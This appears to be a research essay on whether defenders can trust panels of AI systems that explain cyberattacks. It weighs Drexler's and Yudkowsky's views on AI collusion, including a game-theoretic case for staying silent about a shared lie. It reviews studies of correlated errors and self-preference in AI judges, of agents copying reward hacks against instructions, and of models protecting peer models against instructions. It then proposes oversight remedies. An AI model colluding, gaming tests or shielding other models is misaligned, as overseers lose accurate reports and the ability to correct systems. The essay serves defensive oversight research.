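Defenders who can't be sure that one AI system is explaining an attack honestly could ask several and compare their accounts. If the accounts differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the point of disagreement is a good place to start testing. If they match, they may all be true, but the match could also come from collusion, where the systems act together to mislead people, or from correlated error, where honest systems make the same mistake for the same reason. Someone who sees only the finished accounts can't tell which of the three happened.

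### Conditions that make collusion hard

Eric Drexler has argued since at least *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that people can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust. He doesn't assume that the systems are weak or well-meaning. People decide how many systems to use, what each one knows and whom it can talk to, and he argues that some of these choices make a shared lie very hard to sustain. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement, lists the conditions for this. The last column here applies them to explainers.

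| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | With explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Defenders consult 20, not two |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Any single objection starts an inquiry |
| Similar systems | Different histories and opposed objectives | Some explain the attack, while others earn rewards for finding faults |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Nobody reads another's account before submitting their own |
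| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions, hard to observe | A fresh copy with no memory handles each attack |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | No explainer knows which others the defenders consulted |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to work this way. Competing proposals give better answers than a single one, critics catch mistakes, and a fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives steadier results.

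When Drexler discussed the argument online in 2022, one reader asked about copies of the same model, which might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that for some purposes people must count several copies as one source. He added that when communication is limited, copies still can't coordinate around something that only one of them has learned.

### Why Yudkowsky expects cooperation

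Yudkowsky replied that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, people should not expect to manoeuvre them into betrayal. Even with different goals, each system could estimate how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People would be left out because they can't predict the systems well enough to take part. If people could, he added, they wouldn't need 20 systems, since they could bargain with one, or build one they knew would cooperate.

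Another participant thought that systems with different goals would compete for the same resources, so some might side with people against the rest. Yudkowsky endorsed a game-theoretic reply. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1, and value losing it to the other or being switched off at 0. If they defeat people together and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If they expose each other and people switch both off, each gets 0, so even rivals would prefer to cooperate with each other. The coin toss loses its advantage only if each AI minds the other's victory as much as it wants its own, so that losing counts as −1 and the toss is worth 0. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might betray another whose goals were exactly opposite to its own, but he didn't think current training methods could set goals that precisely.

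Drexler claimed only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. He wanted something closer to a theorem before people gave up on a promising approach. Yudkowsky didn't expect a proof. He said that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would surely betray one another, but that the harder question is which systems people can produce with present methods.

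They disagree less about small groups. One commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but still expected two unconstrained superintelligences, as in a debate, to collude.

### When silence pays

To illustrate the dispute, suppose that 20 explainers all know that the account they have given is false. If all of them stay silent, each gets 1. An explainer that reports the lie gets 0.5, whatever the others do. One that stays silent while another reports gets 0.

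If an explainer assigns each of the 19 others an independent 0.9 probability of staying silent, the chance that all 19 do so is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. Silence is then worth 0.14 and reporting is worth 0.5, so the explainer reports. With only six others, silence would be worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so it would stay silent.

Now suppose the explainers all reason alike, so the others will all make the same choice. There is a 0.9 chance that they all stay silent. Silence therefore has an expected value of 0.9, so the explainer colludes. Adding more explainers of the same kind does not change this.

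Drexler expects people to be able to keep systems close to the case where they decide independently, while Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to end up close to the case where they decide as one. An explainer might stay silent without being certain which case it was in. If *q* is the probability it gives to the others deciding as one, silence is worth 0.9*q* + 0.14(1 − *q*). This is more than 0.5 once *q* passes about 0.47, so roughly even odds would be enough to keep it silent.

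Defenders could raise the reward above 0.9, which would make reporting the better choice in both cases. That should be feasible when the explainers are hiding a mistake to protect their scores. It is much less promising when they hope to take control of the world, because people can't offer anything as valuable, and a system that expects people to lose has little reason to believe they will deliver the reward.

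Some evidence suggests that similar models can coordinate without contact. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which models from the same family more often settled on the same choice when they couldn't communicate. But a shared lie is harder to coordinate than a choice from a short list, because explainers that never saw each other's accounts would all have to invent the same false story, down to details that defenders could compare. The true story is an obvious one for honest explainers to agree on, whereas colluders usually have many false ones to choose from. Colluders that can't communicate would do best to tell a falsehood that stands out, such as whatever the defenders already suspect, or to leave out the same fact, which requires no invention.

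### Honest systems that make the same mistake

AI systems can make the same errors without coordinating or having a motive to mislead. Suppose that three explainers are each wrong about 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about the same attack 0.1% of the time. If half of each one's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a false claim in their training data, this happens about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

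The shared cause also makes their agreement less reliable. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an insider took part, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 730 cases with the independent explainers and about once in 17 with the explainers that have the shared cause.

An attacker could supply such a cause on purpose, for example by forging a log that every explainer reads.

Measurements suggest that real models are much closer to the second case than the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after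 the researchers allowed for shared origins. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, compared only those from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that comes from accurate models both being right. This trend is a problem for defenders, because they need capable models to explain attacks.

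Researchers can express the loss as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, together they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges whose errors are independent. The three explainers with the shared cause have a correlation of about 0.47, so they are worth about 1.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured real models that had to pick the better of two responses, using 400 pairs with known answers:

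| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

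GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the three Gemini models. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard each pair was, which they measured by the small models' mistakes. The researchers could not say what caused the correlation.

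Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Because the models' errors were correlated, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were right 91% of the time. People disagreed about many items, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the best single judge did about as well as the panel on this test, and clearly better on two others.

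These tests all have short answers, while an explanation of an attack contains far more detail. Two explainers could agree on a wrong culprit but give different reasons, which would be a useful warning. Defenders should therefore compare the full explanations, including the evidence each explainer relied on.

### Models that prefer answers like their own

Shared mistakes do further damage when explainers check one another, because a model is likely to approve an explanation that rests on a false belief it shares. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. They compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking the other seven gave it, so that a model with better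 answers would not appear biased. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

AI judges often choose their own wrong answer because they don't know the right one, which can look like loyalty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments but replaced each judge's wrong answer with one from another model. The judges voted for these almost as often. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though some of it remained.

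Their criticism applies less directly to the medical experiment, which compared different judges on the same answer. Confusion alone would not explain why a judge consistently ranked its own answers higher. But the models may simply have been consistent, since a model that judges a treatment to be correct will both recommend it and rank that recommendation highly. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference, which is also evidence against loyalty as the explanation.

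Whatever the cause, defenders may miss an explainer's mistake if the reviewer is a copy of the explainer, and using a different model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

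### How cheating spreads without a plot

AI systems that work together can also change each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Agents working alone broke that rule 7% of the time.

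Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

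The agents were imitating what they saw, and nothing in these results suggests a secret agreement. They read a file that the whole team could open, and each wrote and submitted its own code without needing the others to keep quiet. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. Agents with no teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases after being told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

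Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat gave agents both permission to cheat and a method that worked. Permission clearly mattered, because the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. But many agents copied cheats that had never been accepted, perhaps because no honest solution in the file had passed.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems of one type, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of them.

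A group of explainers could go wrong in the same way. If one named a cause without reproducing the attack, and an automatic check accepted its report, others that could read the report might skip the reproduction too. The defenders would then receive a unanimous answer that none of the explainers had tested.

Other evidence comes closer to collusion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from several developers, sometimes acted against their instructions to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be following patterns in human writing, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like "AI solidarity". Whatever the reason, Drexler's critics may be less likely to expose a faulty explainer if they expect people to shut it down for it. Defenders could weaken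 that motive by promising to correct a faulty explainer or keep it in storage.

### Remedies

The remedies that Drexler's list suggests work unevenly, and some that help against collusion do little about honest mistakes.

Consulting systems from different developers is the most obvious way to make their errors more independent, but Hossain and colleagues' results show that it guarantees little independence. Demski worries that companies train on similar data with similar methods, which would explain this. Mixing leading models with much weaker ones increased independence more. The errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok on these pairs, but slightly more accurate on a harder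 set about safety (71% to 68%).

Small models may be too weak to find the cause of an attack that people cannot understand. They would be more useful for checking individual steps, where their different blind spots could help them catch errors that other models miss. Defenders could also give some explainers the network logs and others the captured device, so that a single forged log would mislead only some of them.

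Isolating explainers prevents them from copying one another and makes it harder for them to agree on a story, but it also prevents them from criticising or building on each other's work. Defenders can get most of the benefits of both isolation and discussion by collecting each explainer's account separately, then sharing the accounts among them. Isolation doesn't correct errors the systems acquired in training, and it wouldn't stop the kind of cooperation Yudkowsky describes, which needs no messages.

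It also works better as a precaution than as a cure. Cahyono studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy. They were supposed to accept a partner's result only after reading its complete log, but the log was too long to send. A reward favoured acceptance, and the pairs drifted into accepting summaries. Once this had become a habit, Cahyono tried to end it in several ways, using three different models:

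- Telling the agents that the rewards had stopped left pairs accepting each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model.
- Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair, as long as the reward had also stopped.
- Replacing one agent with a newcomer from a different model, while the rewards continued, let the habit return within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.
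- Allowing complete logs through removed the original cause. The agents then accepted only two of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

The work in these pairs was usually sound, so the agents were waiving a rule more than hiding the truth. But if defenders demand a confirmed cause for every attack and penalise explainers for saying "I could not check this", they create the same pressure to approve whatever a colleague submits.

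Rewarding AI systems for exposing errors would give at least some of them a reason to speak up, as Brin also wants. This depends on people being able to confirm the errors. Otherwise defenders would be rewarding persuasive accusations, and an explainer could gain more by criticizing a correct explanation of an attack that people cannot understand than by admitting that it found no fault. Defenders can avoid much of this problem by rewarding predictions that later pass a test.

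The timing of a warning also matters. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test. After this warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat carried no label, and 82% did if the check had already accepted it. In teams without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Defenders should therefore hear objections before they mark any explanation as accepted. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't write their answers to fit them.

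Planted cases with known answers are the only one of these remedies that measures the problem directly. Defenders would mix staged attacks in with real ones and compare the explainers' answers with the truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate each judge is and which judges share mistakes. If a group gave false accounts of 5% of attacks and couldn't tell staged ones from real ones, defenders using 60 staged attacks would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But they would not catch a group that planned to lie only about one important real attack.

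People can stage only attacks they understand, but defenders could partly overcome this limit by also planting errors in explanations. They could take an explanation of an attack they don't understand, change one step, and see whether the other explainers object. They would know what they had changed even if they couldn't follow the rest of the argument. An explainer that didn't object would have either failed to find the error or chosen not to report it. An objection would show that the explainer can find errors and will report them, at least when it doesn't share the error or have a reason to hide it.
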